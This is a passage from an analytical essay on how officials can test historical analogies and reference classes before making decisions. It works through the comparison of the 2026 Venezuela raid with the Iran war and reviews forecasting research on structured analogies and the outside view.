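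- Scholars have collected records of 2,685 American foreign policy meetings from 1947 to 1988, including all available records of the National Security Council. Snyder, in a study for a US Army War College journal, lists the issues that presidents discussed in council meetings from 1947 to 1993. Either set could serve as a source of ordinary decisions that never became famous.
- Yoel and Revolinsky (2026), in *Introducing the United States Secretary of State (USSOS) Speech Dataset*, offer 17,700 public remarks from 1997 to 2026, which could show how often secretaries of state use analogies in public. They would reveal much less about what anyone thought in private.

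*The Use of Historical Analogies to Make Sense of Novel Events* (Axelrod and Forster, 2013) is the closest thing to a record of the analogies themselves. It collects analogies from wartime and crisis speeches, from meetings that include those of the Cuban missile crisis and the 2003 Iraq War, and from newspapers. For the September 11 attacks, the 2008 Mumbai attacks and the 2011 Cairo protests, it records the analogies that selected newspapers in the United States, Israel, Lebanon, India and China printed in the first seven days, when nobody knew how events would turn out.

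A fair test needs that timing, but the newspapers were not making the decisions, and Axelrod and Forster chose the events because they were important. The speeches are also a poor sample of how leaders think, because the leaders were reassuring an audience that it would win in the end.

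## Checking one analogy on paper, with a worked example

Officials who have to decide this month can't wait for a study of several hundred decisions, but they can check the one precedent they are considering, on paper, in perhaps an afternoon. Ernest May and Richard Neustadt taught officials at Harvard a way to do this and published it in 1986 in *Thinking in Time*.

### Neustadt and May's steps

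The official first divides a page into three columns and sorts her beliefs about the new situation into what she knows, what is unclear and what she only presumes. The third column should expose any gaps she has filled with facts from the past, as people tend to do once they have accepted an analogy. In June 1950 the invasion of South Korea belonged under "known" and a Soviet plan for more invasions under "presumed," yet Truman's advisers were soon discussing where the next attack would come.

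Next she lists how each past case that anyone has mentioned resembles the present and how it differs. Silberzahn & Jones' *The use of history for business decision makers*, a blog summary of the method, adds an entry for what the likenesses and differences imply, and recommends using several cases. Listing the differences guards against the habit May complained of, seizing on a likeness and stopping there. Working through several cases makes it harder to settle on the first one that came to mind.

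Then she asks how the problem began. Neustadt and May borrowed this habit from Avram Goldberg, who ran a New England supermarket chain. When a manager brought him a problem, Goldberg asked, "What's the story?" because the history often showed that the real problem was a different one. Neustadt and May advise going back to the earliest relevant date and marking the main events since. One example is the Soviet brigade that American intelligence noticed in Cuba in 1979. President Jimmy Carter's administration called the situation unacceptable, then learned that Soviet troops had been on the island since 1962. A list of dates would have shown that little had changed.

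Next she writes down her objective, the situation she wants in place of the present one. People can take a goal from an analogy without noticing whether it fits. Someone who thinks of Munich sets out to stop an aggressor, even if the present problem calls for something else.

Finally, she asks what new evidence would change her mind, and by when. Russell Alexander asked the flu advisers the same question in 1976. Neustadt and May also suggest asking each adviser how much of his own money he would bet on a presumption, because advisers who agree on a "strong possibility" may offer very different odds.

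### Asking why the past case ended as it did

Two lists don't show which entries matter. *Strategy Theory Using Analogy* (Carroll and Sørensen, 2024) addresses this problem for business executives. Its main example is the claim made to investors that Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers, would be a Tripadvisor for jobs. Both sites are free, rely on user reviews and earn money from advertising.

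The philosopher Mary Hesse called such matches between two cases horizontal relations. Vertical relations connect the features of a single case to its outcome, and Hesse thought an analogy was sound only if these were causal. Carroll and Sørensen illustrate this with the question of whether there is life on the moon. The moon is a sphere like the earth, but it has no atmosphere. The missing atmosphere matters more than the shared shape, because life as we know it needs air but doesn't need a round planet.

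They therefore advise starting with the conclusion. The analyst asks what outcome the analogy is supposed to predict and why the source case had that outcome. She lists reasons until together they would be enough to produce that outcome, and only then checks whether each is true of the target case.

Tripadvisor succeeded partly because many travelers were willing to write credible reviews for free. That reason carries over to a site for employer reviews, since many people have jobs, though employees may hesitate to criticize an employer in public. A comparison between Facebook and Intel fails the same test. Both were huge, dominant and heavy spenders on technology, but Intel's advantage came largely from the enormous fixed cost of designing and making chips, while Facebook started in a dorm room without that kind of cost.

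Carroll and Sørensen also suggest repeating the exercise with a source case that ended the opposite way. If the target fits the causes of a failure as well as those of a success, that is a warning against relying on the analogy.

Both procedures include likenesses and differences. Neustadt and May's puts more effort into the present, while Carroll and Sørensen's makes the analyst explain the past before comparing anything with it. An official can use both on the same case.

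### Venezuela as a model for Iran

On January 3, 2026, American special forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and took him to New York to face drug trafficking charges. According to Axios' *How the operation to take out Venezuela's Maduro unfolded*, a CIA team had tracked his habits since August, and soldiers had rehearsed on a replica of his house. The raiding party landed at 1:01 a.m. and was back over the sea by 3:29. No American died. Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over the government and began to cooperate with Washington.

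Eight weeks later the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Before the war, President Donald Trump publicly compared Iran to Venezuela, but in a limited way, as a threat to get Iran to accept a nuclear agreement. bne IntelliNews' *US President Trump warns Iran with armada deployment* (2026) reports his January 28 post, in which he said a fleet was on its way to Iran and was, "Like with Venezuela," ready to act "with speed and violence, if necessary."

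On the same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators he hoped that, if Iran's supreme leader fell, Washington could find someone inside the system to work with toward a "similar transition." Washington Examiner's *Rubio* (2026) reports that he expected it to be "far more complex" than Maduro's removal. An opinion article in The National (2026) used the comparison in a third way, expressing hope for a "Venezuela-style deal" in which Iran's regime would survive in return for large concessions.

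Trump's plainest statements came after the bombing began on February 28. The next day he told the New York Times that Venezuela was "the perfect scenario" because only the top leader had gone and most of the government had stayed, Lokmat Times (2026) reports. Fox News journalist Bret Baier then said Trump had described Venezuela to him as a template, according to the Latin Times. Ynet's *Trump seeks a 'Venezuela model' in Iran, experts warn it won’t work* quotes a State Department official who calls the approach "decapitate and delegate." *Trump Warns Iran on Nukes, Cites Venezuela Model* (2026) reports that on August 5 Trump was still saying he was "doing the same thing" in Iran.

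Trump's model was unclear even in the March 1 interview. Drezner's *Good Tactics Do Not Add Up to a Strategy on Iran* quotes Trump hoping that Iran's elite forces would hand their weapons to the people. He then turned to Venezuela, where the security forces had kept their weapons and their jobs.

### The page as it would have looked on February 27

Suppose a member of the National Security Council staff had worked through Neustadt and May's steps on the day before the war began, filling her columns only with what was public by then. This rules out some useful material. For example, Vali Nasr, an Iran scholar, said in an interview after the war had started that Tehran had dispersed authority after June 2025 so that assassinations would do less damage.

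| Known | Unclear | Presumed |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's economy is in deep trouble, and January brought the largest protests since 1979 | Who would govern if the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, fell | Someone in Tehran will do what Rodríguez did |
| Security forces killed thousands of protesters and regained control | How Iran would retaliate if its leaders thought they were about to lose power | Retaliation will be mild, as it was in June 2025 |
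| Between 30,000 and 40,000 American troops are within range of Iranian weapons | What Iran would finally accept in the nuclear talks | Air power, without ground troops, will be enough |

Rubio supplied several of these entries himself. Jewish Insider's *Rubio* (2026) reports his testimony that the regime was weaker than ever but that its crackdown seemed to have worked. The presumptions in the last column are what would have to be true for Iran to turn out as Venezuela did, whether or not anyone in the administration stated them.

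Tandon and Dunlop (2026) had listed most of the differences a month earlier in *Trump turns to Venezuela playbook on Iran, but differences sharp*, an Agence France-Presse story of January 29. They pointed out that Caracas is near the coast while Tehran is far inland. Intermediaries had spent years suggesting a comfortable exile to Maduro, whereas Khamenei had not left Iran since 1989 and came from a religious tradition that reveres martyrdom. They also saw fewer signs of cracks in the Iranian state.

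Some of the similarities were real. Both governments were unpopular, poor and hostile to the United States, and both faced an American fleet. The case for optimism was also stronger than it now looks, because Iran had responded weakly to repeated attacks on itself and its allies since 2023, and experts who had warned of a regional war had been wrong.

The staff member would then add other source cases.

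| Source case | Likeness to Iran in February 2026 | Difference that could change the outcome | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure of Maduro, January 2026 | Weak, unpopular government facing an American fleet | No successor in sight, and Iran can strike American bases | A new leader cooperates within days |
| American strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Same government, same weapons | The strikes hit three nuclear sites and left the leaders in place | Limited retaliation, then a ceasefire |
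| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | Hostile government, no agreed successor | Nobody was proposing a ground invasion of Iran | Quick military success, then years of disorder |

Trump knew two of these cases well. His January 28 post also recalled the June strikes and promised that the next attack would be "far worse," according to Mediaite's *Trump Reveals He's Sending 'Massive Armada' to Iran*. He had long condemned the Iraq War, and Sullivan's *Trump said 'we must abandon the failed policy of nation building'* (2026) describes his 2016 promise to give up regime change. He had also used Iran as a source case for Venezuela. Iran International's *Trump says he could have faced Carter's fate if Venezuela attack failed* (2026) reports that in early January he said a failed raid on Caracas could have ruined his presidency, just as the botched 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran had hurt Carter's.

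American warships began gathering off Venezuela in the late summer of 2025, and strikes on alleged drug boats, seizures of tankers and a blockade followed. Axios reports that for months "plan A" was for Maduro to leave voluntarily. He was willing to negotiate but would not go, and only the raid removed him. The lists leave out this sequence, which suggested that a fleet off Iran would not be enough to produce surrender. Yet on February 21 Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff told Fox News that the president was curious why the Iranians had not "capitulated."

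The Iranian dates show that the problem kept changing. In mid-January Trump threatened Iran over the killing of protesters. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that his advisers expected him to order strikes on January 14, but that he held off partly because ships and troops had gone to the Caribbean. By January 28 he was demanding a nuclear agreement. In February, when reporters asked whether he wanted regime change, he said it "seems like that would be the best thing that could happen."

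So the official could not fill in the objective without choosing among three goals, and the most useful precedent depended on her choice. If she wanted to damage nuclear sites, the June strikes were the closest guide. If she wanted concessions from a government that stayed in power, she could learn from Venezuela, including from the months when pressure failed there. If she wanted to overthrow the Islamic Republic, Venezuela was the wrong case, because Maduro's government had survived without him, and Iraq deserved more attention.

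Some of the evidence that would change her mind was already available. Anyone betting on a split in the regime should have expected one in January, when the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's elite military force, were fighting crowds in the streets, but the Guards held together. She might also have written, "If no senior Iranian has privately offered terms by the day of the strike, drop the Venezuelan plan," and, "If Iran's first response goes beyond its response in June 2025, stop planning for a short war."

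### Why Venezuela gave way

Under Carroll and Sørensen's method, the staff member starts with the predicted outcome, that removing the leader produces a government that obeys Washington at little cost. The table gives one interpretation of why this happened in Venezuela.

| Reason it happened in Venezuela | True of Iran, on the evidence of February 27? |
|---|---|
| American forces could reach the leader cheaply | Partly: Israel had killed senior commanders in June, but a raid on Tehran would be far harder |
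| A deputy took charge quickly, with the military beside her | Nobody knew of one |
| Officials who cooperated could keep their posts | Possible under a nuclear agreement, unlikely in a campaign to overthrow them |
| They believed Washington would attack again | Yes |
| The country could not hit back abroad | No: Iran had missiles, and could threaten oil shipping in the Strait of Hormuz |

Two of the five reasons hold at least partly, one fails, and the other two depend on who was in Tehran and what Washington wanted, so the analogy fits poorly. Repeating the exercise with Iraq gives a more worrying result. American troops took Baghdad in three weeks, but the occupation authority dissolved the army and barred many members of the ruling party from public jobs, which gave armed men a reason to fight. A campaign against the whole Islamic Republic would threaten its armed men in the same way,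 though they would have no American occupation force to attack.

The left-hand column is the weak point because it explains a single event, then eight weeks old, that other readers could explain differently. Someone who thinks Rodríguez gave in only out of fear of another raid needs just the first and fourth reasons, and on that theory Iran looks promising. Her behavior was also hard to read. Brookings describes her denouncing the raid, softening hours later and then hardening again. Carroll and Sørensen accept that people with different explanations of the source will reach different verdicts. Writing the explanation down at least lets them see that they disagree about Venezuela rather than Iran.

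### The war, and what caused it

The first strikes killed Khamenei, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. Iran fired on American bases and Gulf states and attacked ships in the Strait of Hormuz. By early June Rubio had said the war was over, yet Iran attacked American allies again that week, according to the interviewer in Senate Democrats' *Kristen Welker Interviews Donald Trump for Meet the Press on NBC* (2026). American bombing resumed in July. After two weeks the regional commander advised stopping because few of the chosen targets remained, according to Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026). Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026) reports that by late August the fighting had killed an estimated 3,000 Iranians and 18 American service members, and Trump was relying on sanctions and a blockade. The war entered its eighth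 month at the end of September.

The evidence that Venezuela influenced the decision is press reporting, most of it from anonymous sources. *How Trump decided to go to war* (Mazzetti, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a New York Times reconstruction, reports that the president saw Maduro's capture as a sign that the United States could succeed in Iran. At a meeting on February 18, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told him that every option in Iran would be much more difficult. A later New York Times account, published in The Irish Times as *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), also reports that the raid made Trump bolder. Historians have minutes for Truman and tapes for Johnson, but no comparable record of this decision is public. Officials who talk to reporters about a war that is going badly also have a reason to say they had doubts.

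The same articles offer several other explanations. In December, before the raid on Caracas, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, asked Trump to approve Israeli strikes on Iran's missile sites. Trump regarded Iran as a uniquely dangerous enemy, and Iran had plotted to kill him. He told the commentator Tucker Carlson that he had no choice but to join an attack Israel was going to launch. Trump's envoys reported that the nuclear talks would not succeed. Then the CIA learned that Khamenei and other senior leaders would be in the same compound on the morning of February 28, which settled the date.

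Trump had already bombed Iran in June 2025, before the Venezuela raid, so the raid can't explain his willingness to use force against Iran. He may not have counted on a friendly successor either. The Irish Times reports that when the CIA director called Netanyahu's plans for regime change "farcical," Trump replied that regime change would be "their problem." The comparison's main effect was probably to convince him that the war would be quick and easy. Iran's mild response in June also suggested this, and the available accounts don't show how much each influenced him.

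Reason's *There Was No Delcy Rodríguez in Iran* argues that the analogy isn't to blame, because Trump never tried the Venezuelan method in Iran. The raid on Caracas took one man and left the state alone, whereas Trump's first message of the Iran war threatened everyone in uniform with "certain death" and hinted at revolution. The bombing also killed some of the people Washington had in mind as successors. Maduro, too, had an army of ideological enforcers, so the Iranian regime's ideological conviction was not enough to rule out a deal.

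This strong argument shows a weakness in lists of similarities and differences. An official who compares Venezuela with Iran in this way may never compare what American forces did in one country with what they plan to do in the other. The third reason in the causal table reveals the mismatch, because officials who expect to die or go to prison cannot be tempted by an offer to keep their posts.

### Does the procedure work?

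No controlled test of Neustadt and May's whole procedure is well known. The Iran case can't substitute for one, because whoever fills in the columns now knows how the war went. Even if she uses only facts that were public in February, she can still choose the ones that later proved important. If Tehran had given way in March, the same public record would have supported a credible page about a bankrupt government that had backed down before.

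The case shows a limit of the procedure, because the administration already knew how Iran differed from Venezuela. News agencies had published the differences, Rubio had stated the main one under questioning in the Senate, and Caine raised them with the president. Axios' *Trump's top general warns of Iran strike risks* (2026) reported five days before the war that Caine, who had been "all-in" on Venezuela, was much more cautious about Iran. Trump answered in public that Caine thought a war would be "easily won." Like George Ball's paper on Korea and Vietnam, Caine's warnings reached the president but did not stop him.

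The steps on objectives and on changing one's mind might have been more useful, because there is little sign that anyone completed them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Questions Should Leaders Ask Before Going to War?*, James Lindsay concludes that the administration never decided what it was trying to accomplish. He recommends questions by the strategist Eliot Cohen that overlap with Neustadt and May's, such as what the enemy wants and how exactly the plan leads to victory. Lindsay concedes that good questions improve the odds but don't guarantee success.

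Experiments on writing out the reasons for an analogy are discouraging. *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy* (Sieck, Quinn and Schooler, 1999) describes two that used stories from Gentner and her colleagues, including the one about Karla the hawk. In the larger experiment, 128 people, mostly students, read pairs of stories and rated from 1 to 5 how sound a match each pair was. Some gave their ratings immediately. Others first spent three minutes doing a crossword, writing down what they remembered of the first story, or writing reasons for the rating they were about to give.

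| Pair of stories | Rated immediately | After a crossword | After writing reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar characters, same causal plot | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Different characters, same causal plot | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Similar characters, different plot | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Different characters, different plot | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.9 |

People who wrote reasons gave ratings 0.6 standard deviations higher overall than the two other groups in the table. Most of the increase was in ratings of bad matches. People who didn't write reasons rated a match in plot alone about a point higher than a match in characters alone, but the gap was only 0.4 points among those who did.

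What they wrote suggests why. On average, each person listed 27 similarities and 3.5 differences. Many of the similarities were simple, such as that somebody attacks somebody in both stories. A shared causal plot is harder to put into words, and when people claimed that two stories had the same deeper plot, they were wrong a third of the time. People who only wrote down the first story from memory also tended to rate the matches a little higher, though this was not clear-cut in the larger experiment. A staff paper that retells Munich at length might therefore make Munich seem more relevant, whatever its conclusion.

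The first experiment, with 72 students, also found higher ratings after people gave reasons. The students became worse at telling good matches from bad, but the drop was not statistically significant, and Sieck and colleagues call the effect small even when they combine both experiments. Their participants spent three minutes on paragraph-long stories, so an official with a week and a knowledgeable staff may do better.

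These results are evidence against having an official write a memorandum on why a precedent applies. They count less against Neustadt and May's method, which requires a list of differences, because participants left to themselves wrote down far fewer differences than similarities. Sieck and colleagues suggest that more precise reasons might remove the harm. Stating causes, as Carroll and Sørensen insist on doing, is one way to make reasons more precise, but the experiments did not test either remedy.

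It also matters who fills in the page. Carroll and Sørensen distrust the person proposing the analogy, however expert, and suggest bringing in a disinterested outsider or having two experts argue opposite sides. On Iran, that would have meant having someone other than the war's advocates list the differences, and reading that list before the advocates' own.

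## Using many past cases instead of one

Even an official who checks a precedent as thoroughly as Neustadt and May advise has only one case, which cannot show how often things turn out that way. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) gives an example from outside foreign policy. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, its officials compared the site only with Milford Haven in Wales, which they considered the most similar port. Two researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

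The objection was sound even without the spill, which Green and Armstrong think proved it right. Large spills are rare, so the agency needed the records of many ports. It could have learned little from a few clean years at one port, even if no tanker had ever run aground there.

### The outside view

A reference class is a set of past cases whose outcomes someone uses to estimate the odds in a new one. Daniel Kahneman saw how one can help when he worked with a small team writing a course on decision-making for Israeli high schools. He asked each member how long they would need to prepare a proposal for the education ministry, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then he asked a member with long experience of such work how similar teams had done. The man recalled that about 40 percent had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years, and he thought this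 team was probably weaker than most. The team took eight years to finish the course.

The experienced member knew the record but had not used it until Kahneman asked. *Timid choices and bold forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) calls an estimate based on the details of one's own plan an inside view. It argues that decision-makers neglect past statistics because they treat each problem as unique. An outside view starts from how similar cases turned out. *For the love of forecasting* (SAS, 2012) quotes Kahneman calling the result a "baseline prediction," the one you would make if you knew only the case's category. You then adjust it for whatever is special about the case, such as a weak team.

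Dan Lovallo, a professor of business strategy, now regrets the name "outside view". In McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'*, he says people think it means asking an outsider, whereas he and Kahneman meant using statistics.

In July 1965 Johnson's advisers argued about whether Vietnam was like Korea or like France's war. To take an outside view, they would have asked how many governments that sent troops to fight guerrillas in another country had won, and how long it had taken them. Korea might not have counted as one of these cases, because regular armies did most of the fighting there.

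### A formula for weighing cases

Past cases are never equally similar to the present one, and Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, offer a way to take account of this. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler are economists who think people often choose an option because it worked in similar situations. Their formula gives each option a value:

U(a) = Σ s(p, q) × u(r)

Here a is the option, p is the present problem, q is a past problem in which someone chose that option, and r is what happened. The similarity of the two problems, s, runs from 0 to 1. The value of the result, u, is positive for outcomes the decision-maker wants to repeat and negative for those she wants to avoid. For each such case she remembers, she multiplies s by u, and then she adds up the products.

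*A Theory of Case-Based Decisions* uses President Clinton's decision about whether to send troops to Bosnia as an example. The Gulf War would count in favor and Vietnam against, each in proportion to its similarity to Bosnia.

The next table uses invented numbers. An official is deciding whether to send troops to support a threatened government, and she scores results from −10 to 10.

| Past case of sending troops | Similarity | Result | Product |
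|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 8 | 7.2 |
| B | 0.5 | −8 | −4.0 |
| C | 0.5 | −6 | −3.0 |
| D | 0.4 | 5 | 2.0 |
| E | 0.4 | −10 | −4.0 |
| F | 0.4 | −5 | −2.0 |
| G | 0.3 | −4 | −1.2 |
| Total | 3.4 | | −5.0 |

Suppose she also remembers one case of staying out, with a similarity of 0.5 and a result of −1, so staying out is worth −0.5. If she considers only case A, sending troops is worth 7.2 and is clearly the better choice. If she considers all seven cases, sending troops is worth −5.0 and is the worse choice, even though the other six cases are much less similar to the present than A is.

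The formula also describes the mistake of relying on a single case, which it can correct. Gilboa and Schmeidler let s stand for recall as well as likeness, so a case that never comes to mind has a similarity of zero. An official who thinks only of Munich in effect assigns a similarity of zero to every other case.

But the answer depends on the numbers the official chooses. If she halved the similarity of cases B to G, sending troops would score 1.1 and win again. She could also change the answer by moving the zero point, the result she regards as neither good nor bad. If she had lower expectations and scored every result 2 points higher, sending troops would score 1.8 and staying out 0.5. Dividing each option's total by its total similarity removes this second problem, because moving the zero point then shifts every option's average by the same amount. In the example, the averages are about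 −1.5 for sending troops and −1.0 for staying out, so staying out still wins.

The formula gives an option nobody has tried a value of zero. In the example, an untried blockade would beat both alternatives just because the official knows nothing about it. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*, admit that this is not very plausible and extend the formula to count the record of similar options too.

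### What usually follows regime change

Political scientists have compiled lists of foreign-imposed regime changes, in which one state removes another's government or leader. Alexander Downes, who compiled one of the longest lists, published an essay about the findings in 2011. According to Crooked Timber's *Regime Change Doesn't Work* (2011), more than 40 percent of the target states had a civil war within ten years.

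For comparison, James Fearon and David Laitin counted 127 civil wars in 161 countries between 1945 and 1999, or very roughly a one in six chance per country per decade. Regime change looks dangerous beside that rate, but intervention may not explain the whole gap, since governments seldom invade stable countries.

Downes and O'Rourke (2016), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, found that regime change also damages relations between the intervener and the target more often than it improves them. Downes's later book covers two centuries of cases and found that regime change does not make conflict between the two states less likely, according to George Washington University's summary, *Catastrophic Success* (2021).

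Other scholars have used narrower classes of cases. E-International Relations reports that Goran Peic and Dan Reiter studied civil wars since 1920 and found that regime change after a war between states made civil war eight times more likely. This figure is a multiple of the ordinary risk, so it can't be compared directly with Downes's 40 percent. If a country's ordinary risk were 1 percent a year, such a regime change would raise it to 8 percent.

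Results also depend on what the intervener attempts and where. According to a review published by ISSF, an online forum on international security, Downes and Jonathan Monten found that democracy is unlikely to flourish if the intervener only installs a new leader. Even active efforts to impose democracy tend to fail unless domestic conditions favor it.

The effect of choosing a reference class is easiest to see in a small set of cases. Between 1980 and 2011, American forces drove out, or helped drive out, the governments of Grenada, Panama, Haiti, Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya.

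| Reference class | Civil war within ten years |
|---|---|
| All six | 3 of 6 |
| Grenada, Panama and Haiti | 0 of 3 |
| Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya | 3 of 3 |
| All six, plus Germany and Japan in 1945 | 3 of 8 |

Even these counts involve judgment. Afghanistan was already in a civil war when the Americans arrived. A revolt in Haiti in February 2004, less than ten years after American troops landed, killed a few hundred people, enough to count as a civil war under some definitions.

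The second row would have reassured someone planning to seize Maduro, and the third would have worried someone planning a war with Iran. But the rows don't show why the cases turned out as they did. Nearness to the United States does not prevent civil wars. Grenada and Panama were small countries, and American troops were already based in Panama, so the difference between regions may reflect size and American control. An official would do better to sort the cases by those features, as Carroll and Sørensen's method would require.

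### Forecasting eight disguised conflicts

*Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) reports the best-known test of whether listing several cases improves predictions about conflict. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong emailed experts short descriptions of real disputes, with most of the details disguised, and asked them to choose the outcome from a list of three to six. Some experts gave only their judgment. Others listed as many similar cases as they could, noted likenesses and differences, rated each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and matched its result to the closest outcome on the list. The researchers used the outcome of the highest-rated case as that expert's forecast. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

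| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgment | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile takeover of a phone company | 25 | 0 | 8 |
| Artists occupying a gallery | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Athletes' pay dispute | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| Employee's grievance | 25 | 31 | 36 |
| Manufacturer's investment in new plants | 33 | 36 | 38 |
| Appliance maker's deal with supermarkets | 33 | 38 | 50 |
| Two states in a dispute over river water | 33 | 50 | 92 |
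| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 73 | 57 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 46 |

The unaided experts did little better than chance. In a related study, *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green and Armstrong (2004) also found that unaided experts did little better than novices.

Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts, but most of the gain came from the two involving the athletes and the river. The average improvement across the other six was less than 5 points. The experts were volunteers who were not randomly assigned to methods, and those who could think of no similar case were placed in the unaided group. This could have favored structured analogies, though those experts did slightly better than the rest of the unaided group.

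Experts who thought of two or more cases were right 56 percent of the time, against 38 percent for those who thought of only one. Experts who had several cases and first-hand experience of the closest one were right 60 percent of the time, across 23 forecasts. First-hand experience seems to have helped here, perhaps because people know more about disputes they have lived through, although Jervis worried that it gives an event too much influence.

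Each forecast in the experiment used only the case that its expert rated most similar, so the results don't show that several cases outweighed one misleading case, the way they do in the invented example. When Green and Armstrong combined all 210 cases in four different ways, one of which added up the similarity ratings for each outcome, accuracy fell to 39 or 40 percent. Experts who thought of several cases may have done better just because they knew more, or because they had a better case to choose from. The experiment supports searching for more cases, but not combining them.

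The study does support keeping to a rule. After filling in the form, the experts also made their own forecasts, 22 of which contradicted their cases. Those forecasts were right a quarter of the time, while the rule would have been right 45 percent of the time. Discussing the conflicts with colleagues did not help.

The river dispute, in which one country threatened to bomb another's dam, was the study's only crisis between states. Structured analogies did very well on it, but so did people with a single case, whose four forecasts were all correct. The study therefore offers only modest encouragement to a president deciding whether to go to war.

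### Investors and film studios

Business offers larger sets of comparable cases, with results measured in money. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, ran one test with private-equity investors, who buy companies to sell them later at a profit. They found that a reference class of similar cases performed better than a few analogies the investor already knew. *Bias Busters*, a McKinsey Quarterly series Lovallo worked on, describes the procedure. The investors first forecast the return on a current deal by tracing the steps needed to reach its targets. Their median forecast was about 50 percent. They then compared the deal with similar investments in a table and saw that their forecast was more than double the return on the closest ones.

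Simple Model's *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns* gives different figures. It reports that the investors expected returns 50 percent higher on their own deals than on similar ones, and that they cut their forecasts sharply once they saw the gap. The lower forecasts were probably more accurate, unless the investors' own deals really were that much better.

The second test concerned film revenues. Participants saw a poster and a line or two about a new film and rated its similarity to 40 others, which the researchers had chosen by genre, actors and story line. According to Lovallo, adding these ratings to the usual statistical predictors, such as budget, reduced the average error to 25 percent. This method is close to Gilboa and Schmeidler's, since it weights many cases by similarity, and here combining them worked. Wide-release films are numerous and earn comparable amounts, whereas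 Green and Armstrong had a few cases per expert and a different kind of dispute each time.

Lovallo offered the method to the head of a studio, who normally forecast from one earlier film and had never used more than two. The studio head turned it down, even though he would have to pay only if it helped. He picked a dozen films a year, expected to keep his job for only a few years, and did not want evidence that he should have chosen differently. Ford's aides in 1976 similarly feared what a leaked memorandum would show.

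### Who chooses the class?

A set of past cases can be as biased as a single analogy. Green and Armstrong's experts listed cases from memory, so whatever makes Munich easy to recall could also fill a list with similar cases. People can also include or leave out Germany and Japan depending on whether they want a war.

*The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue on a web forum, makes fun of people who choose reference classes carelessly. Its Plato argues that since waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking, life must come from death. When a companion objects that these are different things, Plato answers that research shows the outside view predicts better. Statistics can't make up for choosing a class whose members don't share the causes of the outcome.

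No class of past cases is neutral, but analysts can reduce the bias from choosing one. Lovallo recommends that everyone, including the decision-maker, agree on the cases before anyone calculates the result. Analysts can also start from a list that someone else compiled for another purpose, or calculate the result for several reasonable classes. If every class gives a poor outlook, the choice hardly matters. If the results differ, as they do in the four rows on regime change, officials at least know that they need to argue about which class to use.

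Collecting cases takes less time than people assume. In 2004 Kalev Sepp, a former special forces officer, assembled 53 counterinsurgency campaigns to help the American command in Iraq. McKinsey Quarterly reports that the work took little more than 36 hours, while Lovallo's own accounts vary between 48 and 72. Sepp recorded each side's strategy as well as the result, so his list could suggest what to do as well as the odds of success.

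### Rare events and changed conditions

A percentage based on few cases can mislead. If three of six regime changes were followed by civil war, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 88 percent. Forty in a hundred would narrow the range to about 30 to 50 percent. The flu advisers of 1976 believed that a pandemic always follows a new strain. If they based that belief on three pandemics, an old rule for small samples (add one to the successes and two to the total) would put the chance at four in five.

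When an event has no close precedent, one option is to compare it with a broader class of past events. HEC Paris' *Black Swans Upend Logic* (2025) describes a Barron's columnist who reassured readers after September 11, 2001, that share prices had been resilient after the fall of France, Pearl Harbor, the Kennedy assassination and the Gulf War. No earlier event was much like the attacks, but there had been many frightening shocks. American shares fell by about 14 percent in the first week of trading and recovered the loss within about two months.

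Another reply is to divide the problem into parts that have more precedents. There have been few pandemics like the one in 1918, but the planners of 1976 could have asked how often mass vaccination campaigns had kept to their schedules. Planners of an invasion can ask how often occupations have ended as soon as the invader expected.

Gilboa, Minardi and Samuelson (2020), in *Theories and Cases in Decisions under Uncertainty*, model a decision-maker who relies partly on theories and partly on past cases. After each event, the model multiplies each theory's weight by the probability that theory had given the event, so an event that was unlikely under every theory shifts weight toward past cases. For illustration, suppose theories have a total weight of 0.8 and cases 0.2, and something happens that every theory gave a 10 percent chance. The weight on theories falls to 0.08, and cases now account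 for about 70 percent of the total. This gives officials a reason to turn to history in a crisis, but the model does not guarantee that the old cases still apply.

Conditions may also have changed since the older cases. Downes's list reaches back to the nineteenth century, and Bunk's extract from his essay, *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, describes Hungary in 1919, where a Romanian invasion removed the Communist government and its successor then killed roughly 5,000 people. An official may doubt that this case is very relevant to a country with drones and smartphones. She can give old cases less weight, or check whether the rate of civil war has changed over time. Restricting the reference class to recent decades makes the cases more relevant but leaves fewer of them, and no formula finds the best compromise. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato 2024) quotes Kahneman's warning that intuition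 needs "stable regularities in the environment," and a reference class needs them too.

Using many past cases helps most when a government has done something similar many times, the results are easy to compare, and nobody involved can change the odds by knowing them. The last condition often fails when there is an adversary. An official who had tallied the results of earlier peacekeeping missions would have missed the danger to the Belgian peacekeepers in Rwanda, because those missions had not faced an enemy who had learned from Mogadishu.

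Policymakers also can't judge what a result is worth by counting cases. A list of fifty surprise attacks and their outcomes would not have answered Ball's moral objection to bombing Cuba without warning.

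## Training, software and historians as advisers

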